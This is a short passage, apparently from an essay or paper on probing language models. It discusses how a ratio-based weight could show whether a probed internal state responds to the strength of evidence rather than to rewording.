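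A probe's reading is not a calibrated probability, so the experimenter could not expect it to fall from exactly 0.90 to exactly 0.47. But the weight that Li and colleagues define is a ratio, so scaling all the readings by the same factor does not change it. By varying the strength of the evidence on each side, the experimenter could estimate how many holes drilled by the user would offset one dog falling through the ice. If that number changed when the evidence did, but not when the user reworded her report, the state would be regulated by evidence to a measurable degree.
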